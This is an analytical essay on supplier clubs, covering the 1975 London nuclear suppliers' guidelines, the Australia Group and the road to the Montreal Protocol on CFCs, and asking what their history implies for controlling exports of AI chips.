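# Supplier clubs: how a few producing states have governed a technology, and what carries over to AI chips

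## What a supplier club is and when concentrated production helps it

A supplier club is a small group of producing states that agree common rules for making or exporting a technology, with or without a treaty. Firms own most of the goods, so each government binds its own firms through its own law. Three such groups took shape between 1975 and 1987. From 1975, seven nuclear suppliers met in London to settle what they would sell abroad and on what conditions. The Australia Group began in 1985 with fifteen states, after a United Nations investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war traced precursors to several Western countries (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Precursors are chemicals from which a state can make a chemical weapon, and many of them have large civilian uses. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the states that produced most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons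 (CFCs) negotiated limits on these refrigerants, propellants and solvents, which deplete the ozone layer. The present-day case is AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. Most of the steps in making them are concentrated in a few states, and the United States has used its position to restrict which ones China can buy.

Minilateralism is the idea that a few well-chosen states can settle a problem for everyone else. In 2009, Moisés Naím proposed bringing together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem, and leaving the deal open to any country willing to keep its rules. His example was trade, where the G-20 states account for about 85% of the total. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a blog post, reported some cautious replies. Daniel Drezner agreed in part but pointed out that older and wider bodies lend legitimacy,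 and Stephen Walt doubted that small-group talks achieve much when the great powers disagree. Climate policy has also seen repeated proposals for a club of key states, which Falkner (2015) lists.

An 85% share sounds like plenty. Whether it is enough depends on what the club wants to do with it.

### Two aims, and the tools for each

Export denial aims to keep a product from particular buyers or uses. The nuclear suppliers and the Australia Group pursued it, and the controls on AI chips have the same aim. Mastanduno (2025) describes recent scholarship in which American control of chokepoints in technology and finance lets Washington withhold key capabilities from others. Production restraint, the aim with CFCs, is meant to cut how much of a product the world makes, including what the producers use themselves. A denial club can run its factories at full capacity and sell to everyone except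 the buyers it distrusts. For a restraint club, it hardly matters who buys the product, since a tonne of CFCs does the same harm whoever releases it.

Governments usually block exports by refusing an export licence, which is permission for a firm to ship a given item to a given customer. The government publishes a list of controlled items, and a firm that wants to export one applies for a licence. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) list what officials should consider, including whether the stated use makes sense for the customer, what the receiving state is known to be working on, who the middlemen are, and whether another government has already turned the customer down. Officials refuse the licence if they judge that the goods are meant for a weapons programme or see a significant risk of diversion. A catch-all control also requires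 a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows, or its government tells it, that they are meant for a prohibited use.

Governments license this trade rather than ban it because most of it is harmless. Licensing deals largely with dual-use items, which EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of European Union law, defines as goods, software and technology that serve both civil and military purposes. The same chemical can go to a pesticide plant or a nerve-agent plant. When a government refuses a license, a firm loses a sale that might well have been harmless, and a rival elsewhere may be willing to make it.

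The persistent problem with export denial is that a rival supplier can undercut it, winning the sale by asking for weaker conditions or none. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Gheorghe describes how nuclear exporters with a reputation for strict terms risked losing contracts to laxer ones. Buyers knew this and played sellers off against each other. The buyer's position improves quickly as the number of suppliers grows. By Gheorghe's arithmetic, a buyer that sets four suppliers against one another at a time can arrange 210 different contests if there are ten suppliers, but only five if there are five. Even a buyer who talks to only one seller benefits, because that seller knows the others exist.

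The Australia Group's "no undercut policy" is milder than its name might suggest. If one member has refused a licence, another may grant one for an essentially identical export to the same customer only after consulting the first. The second government may still approve the export after that consultation, since the guidelines leave the decision to its "sole and sovereign judgment". The policy does not cover refusals under a catch-all control.

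### Why a few producers can agree, and what each can block

The economist Mancur Olson (2008) points out in *collective action*, his entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, that when some sellers in a market cut production and the price rises, every seller gets the higher price, including any that cut nothing. Each seller therefore has a reason to leave the cuts to the others.

That reason is weaker in small groups. If there are two identical firms, each keeps half the benefit of whatever it does for the common cause, and half may be enough to make it act alone. The share falls to a tenth with ten firms and a millionth with a million. Two firms also feel the effects of each other's conduct directly, so they have reason to bargain, and Olson expects them to keep bargaining until they reach the best outcome for the pair. Among a million firms nobody bargains, because one firm's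 defection has no noticeable effect on any of the others.

The same reasoning applies when the suppliers are states rather than firms. A government that declines to sell a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, loses the contract, while the added safety goes to everyone. If only three governments can supply such plants, each knows that its own refusal is one of just three needed to block a sale. Three governments also have only three bilateral relationships to manage, while seven have 21 and forty-two have 861. Cheating is also easier to detect in a small group. If only two states can supply a plant and one has refused, a plant that appears anyway was either built by the buyer or sold by the other supplier. With twenty suppliers, any of the other nineteen could have sold it.

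Olson adds that members rarely value the common good equally. The one who values it most will provide some of it even if the others contribute nothing, and the rest get it free, which he calls the "exploitation of the great by the small". This suggests that in a supplier club, a leading state would carry most of the burden while smaller producers keep as much of their trade as they can.

The point about unequal stakes also reveals a weakness in the argument that small groups cooperate better. Keeping a weapon out of one more country takes about the same resources whether five states benefit or fifty. A larger group may then do better than a small one, because it is more likely to include a member rich and worried enough to bear most of the burden. On that view, a club needs a willing leader, and having few members is helpful but not essential.

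A small club also depends heavily on each member. Suppose six states each make 15% of a product, so that the club covers 90%. If one leaves, coverage drops to 75%. Any member can therefore demand a weaker rule in return for staying, and the other five have to take the demand seriously.

Consensus rules turn that bargaining power into a formal veto. CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated their controls on trade with the Soviet bloc from 1949, decided everything by consensus, which in practice meant that no member dissented. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of American export controls, notes that this applied both to individual shipments and to the list of controlled goods. A single objection could stop a sensitive shipment, which favoured denial, but it could also stop any change to the list, which favoured leaving it as it was, however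 out of date. Gheorghe sees the same problem with punishment, because if members must first agree on the penalty, a rule-breaker that expects them to disagree has little to fear.

Each new member of a club that decides by consensus adds another veto. If each member had an independent 90% chance of accepting a proposal, seven members would all accept it about 48% of the time, and forty-two members about 1% of the time. But governments don't decide independently, and large clubs can still agree. The Australia Group now has 42 states and the European Union as participants and decides by consensus, yet Brockmann credits it with the most consistent record of any export control regime in agreeing changes to its lists (though with no major reform in ten years). Its members are more like-minded than those of the other three regimes, all of which include Russia, and that probably matters more than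 the number of members.

Gheorghe's history of nuclear weapons suggests the same. She counts ten states that acquired them by 2014: seven before 1975, two between 1975 and 1990, and one after 1990. She credits much of the slowdown to the suppliers' cartel that the United States and the Soviet Union began to build in 1975. Ten cases and one turning point are weak evidence. In her theory, an effective cartel also depends on milder rivalry between the great powers, which could have slowed the spread of weapons in other ways. Still, if she is right, the small number of nuclear suppliers in the 1950s and 1960s was not enough, because the two largest powers also had to want a cartel.

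### One hundred units

A hypothetical example shows how much the two aims differ in the coverage they need. Suppose the world makes 100 units of a product a year, and a club's members make 90 of them. The other 10 are outside supply, meaning what producers outside the club can make and sell.

The club refuses a buyer who needs 5 units a year. The buyer goes to the outside producers, pays a premium perhaps, and gets all 5. Denial has failed with 90% of world production under control. A second buyer needs 20 a year. Even if it bought every unit the outsiders made, it would have half of what it needs, so against this buyer the same club succeeds. (If the second buyer needs 20 units once, and can wait, it has them in two years. The club has then won a delay.)

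The same club could also restrain production by halving its output from 90 units to 45. If outsiders keep producing 10 units, world output falls by 45%, from 100 units to 55. If they double their production to 20 units, world output still falls by 35%. Outsiders would have to produce 55 units to cancel the cut entirely.

Denial works against a given buyer only when the buyer needs more than outside suppliers can provide. Restraint, by contrast, reduces total supply by the club's share of production times the percentage it cuts from its own output, minus whatever outsiders add.

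| Club's share of production | Outside supply (units a year) | Buyers the club can deny | Fall in world output if the club halves its own and outsiders stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | those who need more than 40 | 30% |
| 90% | 10 | those who need more than 10 | 45% |
| 97% | 3 | those who need more than 3 | 48.5% |

A club with 60% of production can noticeably reduce world output, but it can deny the technology to almost no one. Raising its share from 90% to 97% adds little to its power to limit output but a great deal to its power to deny buyers, so the last few producers can demand a lot in return for joining.

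The calculation overstates how well denial works, because it assumes that the club's 90 units stay where the club sends them, and even a customer in good standing can resell. If 5% of those units are diverted, that is 4.5 units a year, nearly as many as the small buyer wanted. The Australia Group therefore has a guideline that a government should satisfy itself about re-export before it licenses a sale.

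### Four questions for every case

The example leaves four things to find out about any real club.

1. How much outside supply exists? American export law has a test for this, under the name of foreign availability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which cover items that the United States controls for national security, count a foreign product only if the country in question can actually get it, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. Quality includes performance and service life. Ten outside units that run at a tenth of the speed are not ten units.

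2. How much does a determined buyer need? The same rules define a sufficient quantity, for a country under control, as the amount that meets its military needs. The seller's share of the world market does not enter into it. A single plant may be all that one kind of weapons programme has to import, while another has to keep buying year after year.

3. How fast can outsiders expand? Both aims invite them to. A refusal leaves a customer with money and no supplier, and restraint pushes up the price for everyone still producing. Olson expects collusion to pay where newcomers face serious obstacles or costs, and those can wear away. By 1991, according to the National Academies, newly industrialising countries were increasingly able to make goods that CoCom controlled, which left its members to choose between freeing those goods and bringing the new producers into the system.

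4. What can the club offer or threaten? Gheorghe notes that some suppliers stay outside a cartel because they earn more there, free to set whatever terms suit the buyer. To change their minds a club needs what Olson calls selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a party has done its share. An American president who keeps a control in place despite foreign availability must actively negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end it, and for that he needs something to bargain with. CoCom had little. The National Academies found that it offered outside countries no economic benefit as a body for cooperating, and no real penalty for declining. The United States did offer licensing privileges of its own, nine kinds of them, but only a few were worth much.

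## Seven nuclear suppliers in London, 1974–1978

The seven governments that met in London in 1975 already had a treaty covering nuclear exports, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). It counts states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty affirms their right to civil nuclear energy. Every party also agrees to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use. An exporter therefore has to share the technology while making sure that nobody uses it to build a bomb.

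The treaty relies on safeguards to make this possible. Under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, audits a country's nuclear material and sends inspectors to check whether any has gone into weapons. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the treaty accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, an arrangement later known as full-scope safeguards. Article III.2 bars exporters from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless the material is under safeguards.

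The treaty doesn't define that equipment. From 1971, fifteen supplier and would-be supplier states met informally in Vienna to define it, under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. They also wanted export conditions that would allow "fair commercial competition", according to the Zangger Committee's *History*. They produced a trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. Ten governments told the IAEA in August 1974 that they would apply it, in letters that make up the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). The list covered nuclear material above small quantities, reactors and their main parts, heavy water, very pure graphite, plants for making or reprocessing fuel, and equipment for enriching uranium (raising its share of the fissile isotope). Britain worked to keep the list as short as possible, according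 to NonProArchive's *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), a summary of a British government file.

These rules had large gaps. A buyer outside the treaty got easier terms than one inside it, because it had to accept safeguards only on what it imported and on what the imported plant produced. It could run its own uninspected plant alongside. The list also covered objects but not know-how, so a firm could sell the drawings for an enrichment plant without triggering safeguards.

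France had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it could not join the Zangger Committee, which was set up to interpret the treaty. France decided its nuclear exports case by case. In March 1974 a committee of American officials warned that other suppliers might ignore the Zangger rules if they feared that France would undercut them by selling the same items without safeguards. The officials proposed talks among the suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Their report is among the records in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). India's nuclear test in May 1974 greatly strengthened the case for talks.

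### India's test

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. CIRUS had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which draws on British archives. Canada and the United States both asserted that India had diverted their materials, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy". When the minister asked what they should now tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy, Kissinger apparently had no answer.

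A reactor sold under the Zangger rules would have been subject to inspection, so the route India took was already closing when the committee's letters reached Vienna that August, but only for sales by governments that followed the rules. Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, told the British that it might have been wiser not to tie the rules to the treaty, because that made them unacceptable to France. A new group would need a basis other than the treaty.

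### Why seven, and why France came first

Kissinger was a slightly reluctant founder. At a staff meeting on 2 August 1974, he argued that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, and that he did not want his country to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". Olson would expect the United States to carry most of the burden. Kissinger wanted other countries to share it, although he expected Washington to end up leading.

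Later that month his advisers offered him a choice between a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states and a larger, well-publicised conference. He chose the smaller meeting, probably because he thought it would be easier to manage and more likely to end in agreement, according to the National Security Archive. In the autumn the United States approached Britain, the Soviet Union, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

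The Soviet Union had co-sponsored the treaty and could become a major exporter. American officials worried that it might not like being the only communist state among American allies. They suggested telling Moscow that the seven were the "nucleus" of a larger group, which could later include Soviet allies.

By late December, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had accepted. West Germany would join if all the key suppliers did, so its participation depended on France. Japan hadn't replied, and the Americans thought it unlikely to join without France either. France's decision would therefore probably determine whether the club had seven members or four. A club of four would have faced three industrial competitors, all free to sell on easier terms, so France could demand concessions in return for joining.

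France had its own reasons to want some control over nuclear exports. American officials reasoned that the spread of nuclear weapons would erode France's standing as a nuclear power, and that the spread of enrichment plants would hurt its investment in its own plants. France also depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium. But the French feared that they would appear to be joining a cartel of nuclear "haves", and that the other members would outvote or shame them. President Ford raised the matter with President Giscard d'Estaing at a summit in Martinique in December 1974, and months of private talks followed.

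In April 1975 Kissinger gave the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, the assurances he had asked for:

- The group would act by consensus, which gave France a veto.
- Its decisions would not be retroactive, which protected contracts that French firms already had.
- Its meetings would be informal and confidential.

French officials said the result would be the least common denominator. George Vest, a senior State Department official, replied that this was "the nature of such activities".

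The seven first met in London a few days later, on 23 April according to *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council*, a note to Kissinger on the meeting, or on 25 April according to the National Security Archive. Elliott and Lodal reported broad agreement that buyers should renounce nuclear explosives, accept safeguards on what they bought, guard it properly and impose the same conditions on any resale. The governments disagreed about sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. France refused to require buyers of these plants to accept safeguards on their whole fuel cycle, and West Germany generally sided with France. The other governments, whatever their own views, would accept nothing stricter than France would. Elliott and Lodal don't say why, but a government that adopted the stricter rule alone would presumably have lost sales to France.

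### The guidelines, clause by clause

The seven settled their guidelines in early November 1975, and the French government accepted them near the end of the month. The IAEA published the text in 1978 as *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export*, known by its document number, INFCIRC/254. According to Stewart, the 1975 version already contained the main provisions.

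The rules have sixteen short paragraphs. The first applies them to peaceful nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it has joined the treaty. France, which had not joined, had sought confirmation of this because it did not want the rules to discriminate against countries outside the treaty. Under paragraph 2, a supplier ships a listed item only after the buyer's government formally rules out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device, including one for a "peaceful" explosion. Paragraph 3 requires physical protection at agreed levels, which an annex sets by weight. Two kilograms of plutonium, for instance, require the highest level.

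Under paragraph 4, the central one, suppliers may export listed items only under IAEA safeguards, and a supplier may make an exception only after consulting the others. In paragraph 5 the suppliers agree to reconsider their common safeguards requirements "whenever appropriate". This clause is probably the outcome of the dispute over full-scope safeguards, because France would agree only to consider them in future.

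Under paragraph 6, a country that imports an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or the technology for one, must also accept safeguards on plants of the same type that it builds itself. Because it would be hard to prove that a home-built plant used imported know-how, the suppliers agreed to presume that it did if the plant uses the same process, such as gas centrifuges, and starts up within an agreed period of at least twenty years from the start of the first plant.

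In paragraph 7 suppliers promise "restraint", which the text doesn't define, in transferring sensitive plants, technology and weapons-usable material. If they sell an enrichment or reprocessing plant, they should encourage the buyer to let the supplier or several countries take part in it. Paragraph 8 bars the buyer of an enrichment plant from enriching uranium beyond 20% without the supplier's consent. Under paragraph 9 suppliers should try, where "appropriate and practicable", to keep a say in how the buyer stores, reprocesses and passes on weapons-usable material. Under paragraph 10 the next recipient in a resale must give the same assurances as the first, and for the most sensitive items the original supplier must also agree.

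In paragraphs 11 to 13, the suppliers promise to support security in transit, the IAEA's inspection work and plant designs that make inspection easier. Paragraph 14 covers how they deal with one another. They consult on sensitive cases as each sees fit. If a buyer explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, they confer, and in the meantime none of them should undermine a measure that another might take. They should then agree on a response, which could go as far as ending nuclear trade. Under paragraph 15, suppliers should be prudent about technology that the other clauses don't cover. Paragraph 16 requires unanimous consent for any change.

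Those paragraphs did not require a government to report a sale it had refused. A buyer turned down by Canada could try France, and the French government might not know about the refusal. The guidelines were weaker on this point than the Australia Group's later no-undercut policy, which is itself mild.

The trigger list attached to the guidelines repeated the Zangger list with a few additions. Strulak, a Polish diplomat who attended the meetings, singles out heavy-water production among them in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993). The extension to know-how was more important, but it covered only technical data in physical form that the supplying country itself designated as important, and it excluded anything already public.

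Each government wrote to the IAEA that it had decided to act in accordance with the documents, which were not a treaty. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland added that they could not yet fully apply the rules on technology because they lacked the necessary laws.

### What the seven could not agree on

Canada, whose reactor had made India's plutonium, pressed for full-scope safeguards as a condition of every sale. Under the rule the seven adopted instead, a country could import inspected reactors, train its engineers on them and build an uninspected plant elsewhere. France objected that Canada's demand was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that had chosen not to accept them. Before the September 1975 meeting, Stewart writes, the British counted four of the seven in favour and two more who would go along if France did. France had agreed to attend only if decisions were made by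 consensus, so it could block the proposal alone.

British officials looked for a compromise. One idea, which they called contamination, would have extended safeguards to any facility that safeguarded material passed through, so that inspection would gradually spread through a country's nuclear industry. The French had a narrower version, covering material produced in exported plants, and claimed it was nearly equivalent to Canada's demand for full-scope safeguards. Nobody accepted the British compromise. The original American paper had contained the substance of full-scope safeguards, but Kissinger wouldn't risk the understanding that had brought France into the group, and Canada gave way.

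The United States also wanted to require suppliers to be involved in any enrichment or reprocessing plant they sold, so that foreign staff would be inside the building. Other governments objected strongly, and paragraph 7 only encourages such involvement.

Dual-use items, which the officials of the time called grey areas, stayed off the list altogether. A British official later set out the difficulty: treating every such export as sensitive would seriously penalise British trade, and accepting every reasonable-sounding explanation would let some of the goods go astray. The seven knew about the problem and never seriously discussed it. (Pakistan was soon buying its enrichment parts through this gap.)

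Vest told Kissinger, fairly, that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements but could not stop a country from developing a nuclear capability on its own.

### What the exporters wanted: Brazil and Pakistan

During the negotiations, West Germany was selling nuclear plants and technology to Brazil, and France had a contract to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant. The group could not decide on either sale because of the non-retroactivity promise, so the United States took them up bilaterally.

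West Germany's sale to Brazil had made the Americans hurry. In early 1975 they thought the safeguards on it were too loose, and they wanted both governments in a forum where such terms could be discussed. West Germany joined the group but did not give up the sale. In June 1976 the United States asked the group to back long-term restraint on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Most members, including France, were receptive, but the West Germans were uneasy because of Brazil, according to the summary of *George Vest to the Secretary of State, 'London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting'* (1976).

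France told its partners that it had considerably tightened the safeguards on the plant for Pakistan. American pressure continued. In January 1977 British officials noted that the French had gone as far as they could to signal their willingness to cancel, and that Pakistan would not yield before its election in March. France told Pakistan that month that it would not deliver the plant. By then, Stewart points out, Pakistan was trying to build a bomb by enriching uranium instead and was no longer relying on the plant.

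This is weak evidence that the club restrained its own members. A member abandoned only one sale, and it did so under pressure from another government. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reviews both cases, along with Iran and South Korea, and concludes that optimism about America's power to dissuade countries from making nuclear fuel is misplaced. Still, the group may have helped slightly, since the guidelines committed France and West Germany to restraint in any later sale.

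Exporters had commercial reasons to want common rules as well as looser ones. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger of "crass business interests" that call proliferation insoluble and so press on with the sale. But a firm bound by safeguards wants its rivals bound by them too. France said it would harmonise rules to stop suppliers from using laxity to gain a commercial advantage, and the letters of 1978 refer to taking safeguards out of "the field of commercial competition". Britain, a customer as well as a supplier, wanted guidelines that would not burden its nuclear industry unnecessarily. The seven could agree on a common minimum standard, close to what the least willing member already accepted.

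### Fifteen members and a charge of conspiracy

The seven suppliers were discussing enlargement before they had finished the first guidelines. Britain wanted to admit the Netherlands quickly because the two countries were partners in the enrichment company URENCO. The Americans agreed in principle but feared that newcomers would reopen everything the seven had settled. At the November 1975 meeting, even the French argued that a larger group was needed to maintain discipline, according to NonProArchive's *Pages 44-47 from FCO 66758*.

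The seven looked for new members among countries that had asked to join, were actual or potential suppliers, or were likely to share the group's aims. Eight joined in 1976 and 1977: Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Switzerland had waited to join until it had ratified the treaty.

Membership decisions were partly about whom to exclude. The members considered inviting Australia but did not, because inviting one country for its uranium would have meant also inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon. They discussed admitting customer states, possibly including India and Pakistan, but reached no decision. The United States was reluctant to admit Brazil, partly because it did not want to expose its own talks with the Brazilians to the Soviet Union.

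The confidentiality that had made it easier for France to join now caused trouble. Leaks to the press revealed that a group of rich states was meeting in secret to decide what everyone else could buy, and developing countries called it a cartel. Their pride was hurt, but they also had a legal argument, because the treaty promised them the fullest possible exchange and the suppliers had added conditions without asking them. Strulak answers that common conditions were meant to make nuclear trade easier by preventing any supplier from gaining an unfair advantage. That may well be true for the sellers, but buyers are worse off when sellers stop competing on terms, and the common conditions were intended to stop that competition.

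Publication would also help firms, which could hardly comply with rules they had never seen. The State Department hesitated, partly because publication would reveal that the rules did not require full-scope safeguards. The members still agreed at their September 1977 meeting to publish. The fifteen governments sent their letters to the IAEA on 11 January 1978, and the agency released them in February.

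In those letters, the members still disagreed widely about what conditions to put on exports. Poland and Czechoslovakia announced that they would supply listed items only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, known as full-scope safeguards. East Germany and the Soviet Union urged everyone to adopt the same rule. Canada reserved the right to apply further principles. According to Strulak, Canada had required full-scope safeguards since 1976 and Sweden since 1977. Buyers who disliked those terms could still turn to France or West Germany.

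By then the meetings had stopped. In 1977 the new American president, Jimmy Carter, had reversed Kissinger's position and begun to press for full-scope safeguards. Britain and the Soviet Union jointly drafted an amendment to require them. Most delegations backed it at the group's seventh meeting, but France did not, according to NonProArchive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912*. This was the third meeting in a row that failed to change the guidelines. But Carter was mainly concerned with reprocessing, and he moved that debate into a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had sidelined the question of full-scope safeguards.

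The full group met for the last time that decade on 20 and 21 September 1977. Strulak attributes the long gap that followed mainly to commerce, because some suppliers didn't want to go beyond the conditions of 1977. But Stewart's archival research shows that West Germany was among the governments that wanted to go on meeting, along with Britain and the Soviet Union, even though it had its sale to Brazil to protect. France argued that another meeting would revive the suspicion that the suppliers were colluding against other countries, and the Americans thought France would concede no more. Commercial caution may explain why France would not accept stricter terms, but it does less to explain why a group with other work to do, especially on dual-use items, did not meet again until 1991.

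The guidelines stayed in force, and each government applied them at home. Changing them required unanimous consent, and the members no longer met to seek it. The United States had bypassed the Zangger Committee because France would not join it. That committee kept revising its own trigger list through the 1980s, and by 1990 its list was considerably more detailed than the London group's.

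## CFC production and the road to the Montreal Protocol, 1974–1987

With CFCs, unlike reactors and reprocessing plants, the aim came to be production restraint, and the producing states were themselves among the heaviest users.

Industry liked CFCs because they are non-toxic and react with almost nothing. They were the coolant in refrigerators and air conditioners, the propellant in spray cans and the gas that formed the bubbles in insulating foam. CFC-11 and CFC-12 accounted for most of the output, and electronics factories used CFC-113 as a solvent to clean circuit boards.

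In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability made CFCs dangerous. Since nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine destroys ozone, which screens out more than 99% of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation (Los Angeles Times, *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*). At the time, more than half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 used in the United States went into spray cans, according to McDonald's *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (1989), a report for the American energy department. A spray can releases its CFCs at once, so regulators began there. In March 1978 American agencies banned CFCs as propellants, though sprays could still contain them as solvents or active ingredients (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs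 and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*, 1993).

The case against CFCs then seemed to weaken. In October 1984 R. T. Watson, who had chaired a technical working group on ozone, briefed governments negotiating under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). He told them that models now predicted an ozone loss of 3–5% if CFC production stayed at its 1977 rate, down from 18% about five years earlier. Measurements of total ozone from 1970 to 1980 showed no trend. UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work at the First Part* (1984) also records his warning that losses could become much steeper once chlorine passed a certain concentration.

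In 1985 British scientists announced that ozone over Antarctica had been thinning every southern spring since 1977. The "hole" was a loss of about 40% over an area the size of the United States, far beyond anything Watson had described. Rowland said the discovery "changed everything", because it made governments believe there was a problem. The discovery did not settle the cause, and an expedition did not report high concentrations of chlorine over Antarctica until late 1987, about when governments were signing the treaty.

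### Who made CFCs

In 1986 the European Community produced an estimated 440 kilotonnes of CFCs 11, 12, 113 and 114, the United States 300 and the rest of the world 290. The Community therefore made about 43% of the total and the United States 29%, or 72% together. A British minister gave these estimates, which came from British industry, in answer to a parliamentary question in December 1987 (Hansard 1987). The Community negotiated as a bloc, but seven of its members made CFCs: Britain, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The minister said he had no separate figures for them.

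Japan probably came third. By McDonald's figures, its firms shipped about 133 kilotonnes in 1986. The three largest producers together accounted for roughly 85% of the total, and all the others for about 157 kilotonnes.

The Soviet Union was the largest unknown. It used about 38,500 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1975 and published no figures for later years. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body that compiled producers' figures, at first assumed that Soviet output had grown by 3% a year since 1975. *World Production and Release of Chlorofluorocarbons 11 and 12 Through 1981* (1982) explains that the association switched that year to 18%, the rate for 1968–1975. Growth of 3% a year gives about 46,000 tonnes in 1981, and 18% gives 104,000. By 1986, 18% growth gives about 238,000 tonnes, more than the 157,000 left after Japan, so the British estimate must have been based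 on slower growth. Even if the higher figure were right, the Community and the United States would still have made nearly two-thirds of the world's CFCs.

UNEP asked more than 170 governments for data and got 18 replies. At a workshop in Rome, a French delegate wondered how 18 replies could cover 85% of world production, the upper end of UNEP's estimate. UNEP's *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade* show that most of the coverage came from 21 companies that reported to the trade association. The companies' own governments often knew less. The association had no reasonable estimate of China's CFC production and counted it as zero. India's output was small, about 1,800 tonnes in 1982.

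Other countries made 28% of CFCs, so the European Community and the United States had too small a share for export denial to work, but a large enough share to begin restraining production. Halving their output would have cut world output by 36% if other producers' output had stayed the same, but by only 8% if it had doubled.

### Spray cans or factories

The first proposals to limit CFCs internationally came mostly from states with no producers to protect. Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted a draft ozone convention in January 1982 and proposed an annex on CFCs the following year, according to the documents listed in UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985). Norway and Sweden made no CFCs. In October 1984 Canada and the United States, which both produced CFCs, joined the three Nordic states in a common draft. Negotiators called the five the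 Toronto Group. Their draft would have cut emissions by 80% within four years, chiefly by taking CFCs out of spray cans. The European Community instead proposed capping the capacity of CFC factories.

Each side proposed international rules that matched its existing laws. The United States had banned most CFC sprays, Canada had banned CFCs in hairsprays and deodorants, and Norway and Sweden allowed only essential CFC sprays. The Community had decided in 1980 to freeze its members' capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12 and to cut the use of these chemicals in sprays by at least 30% from the 1976 level.

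The Community's ceiling was 480,000 tonnes a year. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) puts its firms' 1984 production at about 310,000 tonnes, so they could expand by about half before reaching it. The American expert argued in January 1985 that irreparable damage might occur before then. Once production reached the ceiling, he said, the cuts would fall on essential uses that were harder to replace than sprays. The ceiling also left exports and imports unrestricted and froze market shares at the expense of developing countries. The Community's expert replied that a ceiling at least guaranteed an upper limit, whereas the Toronto Group's plan would allow CFC use outside spray cans to keep growing.

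Both criticisms were sound. The companies that reported to the trade association made 812,522 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1974 and less than 600,000 in 1982, as demand for sprays fell. Their output was back up to 806,476 tonnes by 1987 because other uses and other countries had made up for the decline. The Community cut its use of CFCs in sprays by 35% between 1976 and 1984, while its exports of the two compounds rose by 24%, to about a third of sales. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) describes the Community's early controls as "of limited effect".

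In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which included neither plan. The convention commits its members to cooperate on research and exchange information, but sets no limit on CFCs. In an attached resolution, governments called for further work on a protocol, a separate treaty under the convention, that would limit CFCs.

### From two workshops to Montreal

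UNEP first tried to get agreement on the facts. In Rome in May 1986, delegates considered eleven papers on future demand, from which an American consultant drew possible growth rates of 1.2%, 2.5% and 3.8% a year up to 2050. British delegates and the European chemical industry objected that nobody could forecast so far ahead, and the meeting settled on a range of 0 to 5%. Over 65 years, that range runs from no growth to a 24-fold increase. The delegates also disagreed about the effects of past regulation. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986), one study of the American spray ban claimed a saving of $165 million from cheaper propellants, and another reached the opposite conclusion from the same data.

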